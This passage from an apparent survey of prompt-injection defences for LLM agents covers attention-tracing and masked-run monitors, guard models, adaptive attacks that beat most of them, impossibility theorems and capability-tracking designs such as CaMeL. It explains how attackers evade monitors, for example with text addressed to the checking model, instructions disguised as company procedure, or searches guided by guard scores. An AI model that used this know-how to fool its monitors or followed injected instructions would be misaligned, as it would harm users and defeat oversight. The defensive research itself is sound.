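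In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) let the monitor read untrusted text, but only the passages that seem to have caused the action. Their reasons are that detectors get worse as their input gets longer, and that most have no explicit definition of an injection.

To find the passages, AgentWatcher uses attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B by default, processes the user's request, everything the agent has fetched and the proposed action. For each fetched token $i$, the program averages the attention it receives from the tokens of the action, written $\text{Attn}(i)$. Single tokens give a noisy signal, so the program scores short windows of $w = 10$ tokens:

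$$S(i) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} \text{Attn}(i+k)$$

It takes the window with the highest score and adds the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after, so that an injected instruction is less likely to be cut in half. It repeats this until it has three separate passages, or about 630 tokens in total. In the mail example, the attacker's address in the proposed call should help it find the hostile message.

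A second, smaller model then reads the passages, a short version of the user's request, the proposed action and a list of rules. One rule defines an injection as text with instructions to the agent that take control away from the original task. Another exempts harmless instructions that the task requires. A developer can add rules, for example that instructions in Alice's email are legitimate if the user asked the agent to read it. The monitor gives its reasoning, answers yes or no, and copies out the injected instruction if the answer is yes. The program can then halt the agent and warn the user.

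On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AgentWatcher cut the success rate of two attacks from 22% each to 1% and 0%, while utility fell from 73% to 71%. With six other models, the attack success rate never exceeded 1%, and utility dropped by at most 4 percentage points. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 31% to 2%, and utility stayed at 99%. The guard model PIGuard cut utility on WASP to 8%, so a monitor that takes the task into account can avoid many false alarms.

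Wang and colleagues report that no attack succeeded on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark that includes helpful third-party instructions, but the agent completed only 48.3% of the tasks. They say some loss of utility is hard to avoid on this benchmark because harmless instructions can look so much like malicious ones.

The written rules probably contribute more to these results than the tracing. When Wang and colleagues skipped the tracing and gave the monitor everything the agent had fetched, the AgentDojo results hardly changed. The tracing helped somewhat more with long documents. In a code completion test, for example, it cut one attack's success rate from 10% to 3%.

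AgentWatcher can trace written answers as well as tool calls, so it covers some attacks that never trigger a suspicious call. In a test where the model summarised government reports, AgentWatcher reduced the success rate of one attack from 86% to 6%. It might still miss an instruction to leave an email out of a summary, because an omission leaves no words in the answer to trace.

A check takes 8.2 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, so Wang and colleagues suggest checking only high-risk actions, such as running commands or using passwords. The monitor can also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. In their sample output, the user wants to pay an electricity bill and the agent's next call only looks up a date, but the monitor flags it because one passage contains a request for a money transfer. Anyone who can get an obvious injection into the agent's input could halt the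 agent this way. Wang and colleagues measured utility only without attacks, so their figures don't include tasks halted this way.

### Running the agent again without the request

MELON has no model that writes a verdict. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that an agent under an attacker's control no longer depends much on what the user asked for. In symbols, if $T$ is the user's request, $A$ the agent's earlier actions and $O'$ the fetched data with an injection in it, then a successful attack means that

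$$P(\text{next action} \mid T, A, O') \approx P(\text{next action} \mid O')$$

At each step, MELON therefore runs the main model a second time, with the fetched data but without the user's request or the earlier actions. Instead, the model gets a neutral prompt to summarize the data and carry out any instructions it finds there. If the data contains no instructions, this masked run should produce a summary and no tool calls. If the data includes the hostile email, the masked run will probably produce a tool call that forwards the private messages to the attacker.

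The program compares the tool calls from the two runs. An embedding model turns each call into a list of numbers, and MELON halts the agent if a call $c$ from the original run is close enough to any call $h$ from the masked runs so far:

$$\text{sim}(c, h) > 0.8$$

For email, MELON compares the recipients and ignores the message, because the two runs may word it differently. It keeps earlier masked calls in the comparison because the original agent may do some of the user's work before turning to the attacker's task. In the mail example, both runs propose emailing the same stranger, so MELON stops the call. If the original agent resists the injection, its calls match none of the masked calls and it can continue.

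With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON cut the success rate of the strongest of four attacks from 51.0% to 0.95%, and the average over all four from 16.1% to 0.24%. Zhu and colleagues also tested a detector that asked GPT-4o whether the fetched data contained malicious instructions. It let through only 1.3% of attacks on average, but the agent completed the user's task in 20.8% of attacked runs, compared with 58.8% with MELON. The rate was lower because the detector halted the agent whether or not the injection had worked.

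MELON lowered utility more when nobody was attacking, from 80.4% to 68.0%, or twelve fewer tasks out of 97. It raised false alarms on nine tasks, and in all nine the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from somewhere else, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real security risks and that MELON was right to stop them. They have a point, since an attacker might be able to edit the list. But a user who wrote the list will see an assistant that refuses to do its job, and people will often want agents to work through a list. Repeating the user's request after the fetched data raised MELON's utility to 76.3%, with an average attack success rate of 0.32%.

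MELON also roughly doubles the number of calls to the main model, although the two runs can happen at the same time.

Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON on three models. In 48 of them, the attacker wanted the agent to write something in its answer, such as a recommendation to make an expensive purchase. MELON can't detect these attacks because it compares only the tool calls from its two runs. Comparing the written answers as well raised the strongest attack's success rate to 17.3%, because the two runs produced different text even when they made the same harmful call.

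The paper's title calls the defence provable, but the guarantee applies to an extended version with many masked runs, each using a different neutral prompt. If the average similarity over $n$ runs has to exceed a threshold $\theta$, and its expected value under attack is $\mu_V$, the chance of missing the attack is at most

$$e^{-2n(\mu_V - \theta)^2}$$

With $n = 100$, $\mu_V = 0.7$ and $\theta = 0.5$, this comes to about 0.03%. The formula assumes that the runs err independently, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same attack text each time. It also assumes that $\mu_V$ is above the threshold, but an attacker would try to lower $\mu_V$. A hundred masked runs at every step would be far too expensive for most products.

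AlignmentCheck, AgentWatcher and MELON all have results for AgentDojo's standard attack, which presents the injection as an important message:

| Monitor | Agent's model | Attack success rate, without and with monitor | Utility, without and with monitor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | Ten models, recorded runs | 17.6%, 2.9% | 47.7%, 43.1% | A call to a large model at each step |
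| AgentWatcher | GPT-4o | 31%, 1% | 73%, 70% | About 8 seconds per check |
| MELON | GPT-4o | 51.0%, 0.95% | 80.4%, 68.0% | A second run of the main model at each step |

The undefended rates for GPT-4o differ by 20 percentage points, so the teams didn't run identical tests, and small differences between the monitors mean little. None of the rates in the table was measured against an attacker who adapted to the monitor.

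### What a monitor loses when it can't read the data

Keeping untrusted text away from a monitor also hides the evidence that could justify an unusual step. For example, in one of Meta's test cases, the agent took its instructions through a messaging tool, and the user had sent it a long shopping list. A later product search returned injected text that posed as the user, called off the shopping and asked for a list of saved apartments. The agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, concluded that the user had changed their mind. Chennabasappa and colleagues tried six Llama models as the monitor, and all six flagged the switch.

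They were right, but a user who really had changed their mind could have produced much the same trace. The difference was that the new request arrived with the results of a product search rather than through the messaging tool. A monitor that reads tool results could have checked this. AlignmentCheck doesn't read them, so it can only judge by how abrupt the change looks.

A developer can choose whether a monitor allows or blocks doubtful actions. AlignmentCheck is instructed to allow them, which preserves utility but can let through attacks that resemble the user's task. Blocking them would catch more of these attacks but also stop more legitimate tasks.

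Removing the fetched data doesn't keep the attacker's words out completely, either. A monitor has to read something about the action, and the main model may have copied parts of it, such as the recipient's name or the message body, from the hostile email. AlignmentCheck also reads the agent's reasoning, which may repeat the attacker's claims as facts. Shi and colleagues point out that an attack by this route must get the main model to write a call and then mislead the monitor through the wording of that call. This is harder than misleading a monitor that reads the email itself, but it is still possible.

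Shi and colleagues suggest redacting or paraphrasing the call before the monitor reads it, or adding a warning. LlamaFirewall can scan AlignmentCheck's input with Prompt Guard 2, which looks only for known attack phrasing. Redaction is more thorough, but it also removes evidence the monitor needs. Without the message body, the monitor can't detect that a reply contains private correspondence, and without the recipient, it can't detect that the reply is going to a stranger. Ordinary code could replace some of the risky text with facts it can check, such as whether the recipient is in the user's contacts.

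How much context a monitor needs depends largely on the request. If the user asks for a summary of their emails, the agent has no reason to send messages, so a monitor can block them without reading the emails. If the user asks the agent to deal with whatever needs attention, the reasons for every legitimate action are in the emails, and a monitor that can't read them will either approve most actions or block most of them. AgentWatcher can read them. A rule that trusts emails from the accounts department would let the agent pay a genuine invoice, but it would also help an attacker who had broken into that department's account. For requests this broad, the agent may have to ask the user before it sends or pays anything.

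## How guards and monitors fare when attackers adapt, and why they fail

AlignmentCheck, AgentWatcher and MELON all cut attack success rates to a few percent or less on AgentDojo, but those attacks were not adapted to the monitors. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

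### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

Two of the twelve defences were for jailbreaks and ten were for prompt injection. Of the ten, two change the prompt (spotlighting and repeating the user's request after the fetched data), two are trained models (StruQ and Meta SecAlign) and four are guards (Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Model Armor). The other two, DataSentinel and MELON, depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as a secret key or the wording of a hidden prompt.

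Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences with gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, choosing the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence. They tested the guards and MELON using an automated search and a public contest with over 500 participants. In the search, a language model repeatedly revised the attack text based on earlier results. The search could query the defended agent up to 800 times per case, and when it attacked a guard, it also received the guard's verdict and confidence score.

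The search ran on 80 cases from AgentDojo's Slack, travel and workspace applications. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, plus the search results for GPT-5 Mini:

| Defence | Utility | Static attack | Search | Median queries to first success | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
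| Repeating the request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI's detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

PIGuard held up best of the four guards, but the search still beat it in 71% of cases. It also cut the agent's utility from 74% to 39%, or 34 fewer ordinary tasks completed out of 97, so some of its resistance may come from flagging too much. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the small signs of robustness they found in guards would remain if someone tuned the guards to an acceptable false positive rate.

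MELON stopped the static attack completely on Gemini. Against Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the search got past MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how it works, and in 95% when the attacker had the paper and the code. MELON relies on an injected instruction producing the same tool call with and without the user's request, but the search found texts that produced the harmful call only when the request was present.

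Meta SecAlign's developers trained it to ignore instructions in data, and AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against it. A search-based attack raised this to 96%. Against StruQ, a reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case. The same kind of attack got past DataSentinel and made the main model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

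### What these percentages mean

A 90% success rate means that at least one of the search's attempts succeeded in 90% of cases, even if most attempts failed, so the share of hostile emails that get past a guard could be lower. The search also tuned each text to one user request and one goal, whereas someone who sends hostile emails to strangers has to guess what they will ask their assistants to do. Shi and colleagues gave their attacker the harder problem of finding one text that works on many users.

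The attacker also had better feedback than many real attackers would. This feedback is realistic for open guards such as Prompt Guard and PIGuard, because anyone can download them and read the scores. But a company that runs a private guard can hide its score and may notice hundreds of similar failed attempts, so the percentages can't be used to predict how often attacks succeed against products in use. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. Even a defence that survived wouldn't have been proved secure, since a better search might still break it.

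The results also can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so the benchmarks differ, and they warn against comparing the figures. Even within AgentDojo, the order of the defences changes with the main model. Spotlighting did almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with GPT-5 Mini it had the lowest attack success rate in the table, slightly below PIGuard's. With 80 cases, a rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the differences between Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Model Armor may be due to chance.

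At least one human tester succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to about 500 of them worked on each scenario and the search ran once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search. The participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody had told them that a defence might be present.

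### Eight defences on Gemini

Shi and colleagues had compared static and adaptive attacks more directly a few months earlier. They tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0, four that changed the prompt and four that classified the attack, against three search methods each. For the static attacks, they ran the search against an undefended Gemini, then tried the resulting texts with the defence on. For the adaptive attacks, they kept the defence on throughout the search.

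The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 combinations. Some defenses already did poorly against static attacks. A filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability let the best attack through more than 90% of the time, even with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. Most of the attacks used natural language, which such a filter is unlikely to flag.

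In the other eight combinations, adapting to the defence made the attack worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback without removing the weakness. The search then gets stuck, but an attack text developed on the undefended model still works. Researchers found the same problem years ago in defences for image classifiers. A low success rate for adaptive attacks can therefore mean that the search failed, so a sound test should also include attacks transferred from an undefended model.

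Two of the eight defences did well in the adaptive test. One was the user instruction classifier, the monitor that reads no fetched data. The other was a warning placed after the fetched data, which held the strongest search method to 10.8%. The warning told the model not to reveal private information, so it would also hinder users who want to share some. The attacker in this test needed only one extra tool call. Shi and colleagues think the warning and the classifiers probably fit this simple setting too closely and might struggle with attacks that use several calls.

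### Further tests in 2026

Before Nasr and colleagues' work, Zhan and colleagues had also broken a whole group of defences. Their adaptive attacks beat all eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). Several groups have since run tests with weaker assumptions about the attacker.

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open language model, with 4 billion parameters, to attack defended models when it could see only their outputs. The attacker trained on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and was tested on 13 benchmarks against eight defences. No defence both resisted the attacks and kept high utility on harmless inputs. The attack also worked on agents running GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 nano. These results answer part of the objection that Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker too much information,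 although *PISmith*'s attacker could still query the defended model freely during training.

Testing with a weaker attacker can also produce a success rate that is far too low. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), a trained attacker succeeded in 36.6% of cases against GPT-5 nano in AgentDojo's banking application, while evolutionary search with the same number of queries succeeded in 13.9%.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports over 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep a model from revealing secrets in its prompt. Every defence that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check in ordinary code, which inspected each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The task is narrow because the check can search for a known secret, and an agent cannot recognise every harmful email that way.

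By late 2026, the main models themselves had become much better at resisting prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write that static attacks have not been effective on frontier models since mid-2025. Attacks collected in the Gray Swan competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether developers had solved the problem, the researchers built a stronger attacker, a team of agents that share notes as they search.

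The test used 100 invented scenarios, each with an attacker's goal that was unrelated to the user's task but usually harmless, such as logging someone's vital signs during a tutoring task. When the goal is harmful, such as sending passwords to a stranger, a model can refuse because it recognises the harm, without being any better at ignoring instructions in data. Harmless goals rule out that reason for refusing. The attacker found texts that worked against even the most robust models, and every model's resistance fell considerably as the attacker became more capable. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, all strong open-weight models, had remarkably low resistance.

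Kurakin and colleagues switched off Gemini's defences outside the model, so we can learn little about guards or monitors from their results. The results do suggest that a guard will face better attacks as the models that write those attacks improve. The researchers also say that most teams keep their adaptive attackers private to prevent misuse, and that the only reproducible open-source one they found had very low success even against older models. Outsiders therefore can't simply rerun the 2025 attacks on a new guard to see if it does better.

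### Six root causes

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, published in November 2025, tried to explain why defences fail. "IPI" stands for indirect prompt injection. They ran nine defences on three benchmarks, and two of them separately read the logs of every attack that got through. They traced the failures to six root causes:

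| Root cause | Example from the tests |
|---|---|
| Imprecise control over which tools the agent may use | A defence chose an attacker's tool because it resembled the one the task needed |
| Imprecise control over the details of a call | The plan allowed a payment, and the attacker supplied the recipient |
| Incomplete isolation of hostile text | Untrusted text reached the planning model by a route the designers had overlooked |
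| Errors of judgement by checking models | AlignmentCheck approved opening an account when the user had asked for a comparison of investments |
| Gaps in the security rules | Rules written by a model allowed a payment but didn't limit who could receive it |
| Poor generalisation by trained models | Meta SecAlign did poorly on injections in tool results, perhaps because its training data came mainly from documents |

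Errors of judgement caused most of the failures of guards and monitors. Four of the other causes are in the plans, permissions and rules around the model, so a system can fail even when its checking models make no mistakes.

The sixth cause may also explain part of Gemini 2.5's uneven results. When Shi and colleagues trained it to ignore injections, the training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The strongest attack later did much better with the calendar than with email.

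### A guard is a model and makes a model's mistakes

A guard learns to separate safe from unsafe text using the examples in its training data, and it can misclassify new text. Ordinary classifiers make such mistakes occasionally and by chance, but an attacker deliberately searches for a guard's mistakes and needs to find only one.

Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers. A small change to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, so some teams added a second model to detect altered pictures. Attackers then found changes that fooled both models at once. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern with prompt injection guards. When a guard is present, an attack must get past it and still redirect the main model, but a search can work on both goals together.

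Larger models make these mistakes too. In the AlignmentCheck example, the monitor first identified that opening an account didn't match the user's task, but then allowed the call because the agent might need an account to reach the data. AlignmentCheck's instructions to allow doubtful actions make this kind of mistake more likely.

Recognising an injection and resisting it are also separate abilities. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark built largely from injections on live websites, tested sixteen models as detectors and fifteen of them as agents. Some models could identify an injection when asked to look for one, yet followed the same injection while carrying out a task. This supports using a separate guard, since a model may do better when detection is its only job. It also means that a high detection score is poor evidence that the same model is safe to use as an agent.

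### Text can address whoever reads it

An attacker can aim hostile text at any model that reads it, including a monitor, as Marco Buono's example showed in 2022. Ji and colleagues tested this on MELON and Task Shield, a monitor that uses language models to check whether each tool call serves the user's task. Their attacks had separate parts for the agent and for the models checking it. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from 2.07% to 5.37% against Task Shield and from 0.95% to 4.53% against MELON.

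These rates are still low, and a developer might reasonably accept them. But Ji and colleagues wrote the attacks by hand and made little effort to improve them. Nasr and colleagues used an automated search and reached a 95% success rate against the same MELON design on a different main model. The change of model may explain some of the difference, but the greater effort put into the attacks probably explains more.

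### Hostile instructions can look like office work

Many of the texts that got past the guards in the October 2025 tests read like notes about company procedure. They were not plainly harmful and did not openly conflict with the user's request. Nasr and colleagues argue that a guard reading such a text out of context can't flag it without also flagging harmless text much more often. The loss of utility with PIGuard and Protect AI's detector shows that guards in their tests were already flagging harmless text.

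Monitors have more context, but attackers can make their attacks resemble the user's task. Ji and colleagues had a language model rewrite AgentDojo's attacks to use the tools the user's task required, or similar ones. The attack success rate against the monitor AlignmentCheck rose from 0.84% to 3.37%. AlignmentCheck was less effective on Agent Security Bench, where the attacker's tools imitate legitimate ones. It cut the average attack success rate from 31.0% to 13.8% there, compared with 15.6% to 1.7% on AgentDojo. A developer who had seen only the AgentDojo figures would have expected about one-eighth as many successful attacks.

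DataSentinel can miss attacks that contain no instruction. Liu and colleagues suggest also checking whether the text reads naturally, but many of the attacks that beat other guards would pass that check. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* points out that DataSentinel works only if obeying the attacker and obeying the detection instruction produce visibly different outputs, and the attacker has some control over whether they do.

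### Each refusal tells the attacker something

When a guard blocks a text, the attacker learns that this version failed. If the guard also returns a confidence score, the attacker can tell whether a change brought the text closer to passing. Hiding the score should therefore slow an automated search for a text that passes, and hiding the verdict should slow it further.

Yin and colleagues trained an attacker against strong defences, which blocked nearly everything it produced early in training. With so few successes to learn from, an attacker trained with a standard method kept a success rate near zero against Meta SecAlign. The attacker improved steadily once they changed the training to make better use of rare successes, so the limited feedback had only delayed the attack.

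An attacker can also prepare without testing against the guard. In eight of the 24 Gemini combinations, texts developed with no defence present did better than texts developed against the defence. Keeping the guard's output secret would not have stopped the texts developed without it. Secrecy helps most when the attacker has no similar system to practise on, which is hard to ensure if the product uses a public model and a downloadable guard.

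### A small guard may not understand what the main model does

A guard that checks every page has to be fast and inexpensive to run, so it is usually much smaller than the main model. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes how a filter therefore has to decide after a fairly shallow analysis, while the main model can reason at length about the same text. The main model may understand a language, an encoding or a long chain of hints that the guard can't.

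A larger guard narrows this gap but costs more to run. If it is as large as the main model, the developer pays for two large models, and the guard may have the same weaknesses as the model it protects. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that improving a single detector brings diminishing returns, and that a detector that scores ten percent better on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder to evade. It recommends combining signals that work in different ways, so that a single injected text has to evade all of them.

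### What theorems say about filters

Several papers try to prove that some failures are unavoidable. The proofs depend on assumptions that don't all hold for real products.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters placed outside a language model. Their main theorem is that for any source of widely varied harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that meet two conditions. The adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial source from the harmless one.

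The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved. These are cryptographic problems that are quick to set but impossible to solve quickly. The theorem also assumes that the filter can't inspect the model's internal workings. Most importantly, it shows only that such a model exists, and the model in the proof was built for the purpose. Ball and colleagues accept that its behaviour may be contrived, but respond that weaknesses that first looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016.

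Two further theorems cover filters with much more computing time, including any that run in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical algorithm. They rely on weaker cryptographic assumptions but assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, so they are less relevant to an ordinary email assistant, whose model follows a stranger's text by mistake.

Another theorem concerns filters that check a model's output, which is closer to what a monitor does. For every language model, there is another with a similar running time, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model, can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. But the standard of harm is one constructed for the proof, and Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. It is fairly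 easy to check that private mail does not go to a stranger, but much harder to check that a summary does not mislead the user.

*LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that filtering outputs by their meaning can be undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case. It also shows that someone can combine permitted outputs into a forbidden one. This suggests that a monitor that approves an agent's routine steps one at a time can miss what they achieve together. Neither argument gives an error rate, and a monitor with a short list of tools to check has a much smaller problem than one that must judge every possible output.

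Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, look inside the main model. Their preprint asks how well anyone could tell, from the model's internal representations, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. Let $P$ be the distribution of representations of trusted instructions and $Q$ the distribution for untrusted content. If both kinds of text are equally common, the smallest possible error rate is

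$$\frac{1}{2}\big(1 - \text{TV}(P, Q)\big)$$

Here $\text{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap makes some errors unavoidable. With a distance of 0.98, for example, even the best method would be wrong 1% of the time.

Pant and colleagues conclude that a model can't guarantee perfect protection if it processes instructions and data in shared representations with no enforced separation. Their result formalizes David C's view that language models have no built-in boundary between the two. It doesn't measure how much instructions and data overlap in any real model, so the unavoidable error could be 20% or one in a billion. It also doesn't apply to a rule in ordinary code that blocks an action regardless of how the model interprets its input.

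Taken at face value, these theorems rule out a perfect filter for every possible model. They don't explain why the search beat Prompt Guard in 94% of cases, because that guard failed on attacks in readable English that didn't rely on any cryptographic limit.

### Whether guards still stop unskilled attackers

Defenders can reply that few attackers run hundreds of automated queries. Ji and colleagues consider fixed templates the most practical threat, because real attackers usually have limited computing power and know little about the system. Nasr and colleagues also think guards are useful against unsophisticated attacks, even though they broke all four. The web scans support this view, since nearly all the injections Khodayari and colleagues collected used stock phrases.

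Some guards in the October 2025 tests failed to stop even a simple attack. AgentDojo's standard static attack succeeded in 30% of cases against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard and MELON cut this to zero, and Protect AI's detector halved it. Prompt Guard and Model Armor gave little protection, with the attack still succeeding in 26% and 28% of cases respectively. Prompt Guard's makers designed it for explicit jailbreak phrasing, which may explain its result.

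A guard can also be redundant. The same static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so PIGuard could not improve security in that test, but it reduced the agent's utility from 72% to 54%. As main models get better at ignoring crude injections, a guard is worth its false alarms only if it catches attacks that the main model misses. In *BrowseSafe++*, the highest-scoring general model used as a detector wrongly flagged about 14–15% of harmless pages, which would be far too many for everyday browsing.

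Guards raise the attacker's costs slightly. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence and between 20 and 46 with a guard or MELON. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on a highly successful attack text for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so even the largest of these increases, 33 queries, would probably cost less than a dollar. The true increase is somewhat larger, because the median leaves out cases where the search never succeeded. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5 Mini raised the median from 13 to 58, more than any guard did.

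Results from the human contest were less consistent. With MELON on, the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning dropped from 11.1% to 0.4%, which would mean about 28 times as many attempts per success. Against GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, the share rose slightly with MELON, from 1.9% to 2.4%. With Prompt Guard, the share against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A guard is unlikely to help an attacker, so participants' skill and effort probably differed between the versions with and without the guard. These rates are too noisy to estimate how much harder a guard makes an attack.

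Developers may be able to make guards harder to beat by generating new attacks throughout training. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when trained this way, and then only against the kinds of attack used. *WARD* (2026) applies this approach to a guard for web agents, repeatedly searching for attacks that pass the current guard and training the guard on them. The finished guard detected nearly all attacks in four benchmarks that differed substantially from its training data. The paper also tests it against attacks aimed at the guard itself.

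That is better evidence than a static test, but the same team built the guard and the attacker. DataSentinel was also trained on attacks generated during training, and it did well in its makers' adaptive tests, but not when Nasr and colleagues attacked it with a different method. Defences that fix the agent's plan or enforce rules on its actions have been tested less against adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan before reading untrusted data, because the attack would necessarily fail in most of the study's scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test in which the attacker knows the rules and optimises against them. It stated in June 2026 that nobody yet knew whether such defences would hold.

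## Limits enforced by code outside the models

Guards and monitors have to recognise an attack to stop it, and adaptive attackers got past most of the twelve defences in the October 2025 study. The alternative is to assume that an attacker can take over any model that reads untrusted data, and to write ordinary code that limits what the model can then do. If that code blocks every message to a stranger's address, the attacker can't get one sent by rewording the attack. Deciding what to block is hard because the code does not understand the task.

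### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models and a controller. The main model, which he calls privileged, reads the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that passes material between them. It stores fetched data and the quarantined model's answers in variables, and gives the main model only the variables' names.

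If the user asks for a summary of their unread mail, the assistant works like this:

1. The main model asks for the unread mail. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The main model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the real text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The main model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The hostile email reaches only the quarantined model, which may obey it but has no tool for forwarding anything. The model could still write a summary that includes an image whose web address contains private data, and displaying the image would send that data to the attacker. Willison would therefore restrict links and images to approved sites. That restriction wouldn't stop a summary from persuading the user to copy private data into a website.

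The main model may read the quarantined model's answer directly only if the answer has to come from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and therefore contains no new instruction. Everything else has to stay in variables. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the main model would undo the protection.

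The pattern also has a flaw that Willison had missed. It protects the choice of steps but not the values used in them. Google DeepMind's paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* pointed this out, as Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The main model then follows its plan and sends the document to whatever address is in the variable.

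### CaMeL, step by step

The DeepMind paper introduced CaMeL, which keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The main model receives only this request, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
message = latest_email()
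bob = quarantined_model("Bob's address", message, must_be=EMAIL_ADDRESS)
send_email(to=bob, subject="Tomorrow", body="Reminder: we meet tomorrow.")
```

The main model hasn't read the email, so nothing in the email can add a step to the plan.

A purpose-built interpreter runs the program. At the second line, the quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. Its answer must be formatted as an email address, so the model can't pass on a paragraph of instructions, but it can return the wrong address.

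The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. A value derived from another value inherits its source:

| Value | Source | Could an outsider have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and body of the reminder | The user's request | No |
| `message` | An email | Yes |
| `bob` | Derived from `message` | Yes |

Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the rule for sending mail, which in this example requires a trusted recipient. The message goes out if the user's policy lists the address as known; otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it. An attacker who tricks the quarantined model into returning their own address still has to get past this check.

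If the user asks only for a summary of their unread mail, the plan contains no call that sends anything, so there is no step that an injected instruction could hijack to forward private messages.

The design can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own device. The company hosting the main model would then receive the user's request but not their mail.

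*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within the kinds of attack CaMeL covers. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

AgentDojo's attacks are static, but this matters less for CaMeL than for a guard, because CaMeL's rule checks the source of an address regardless of the email's wording. To succeed, an attacker would need a mistake in the rules or tags, or an action that the rules allow.

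CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two side channels in their own system, through which private information leaks from the program's behaviour without anyone sending it. In one, the attacker makes an error depend on the private data, so whether the error occurs reveals something about that data.

### FIDES and labels for trust and secrecy

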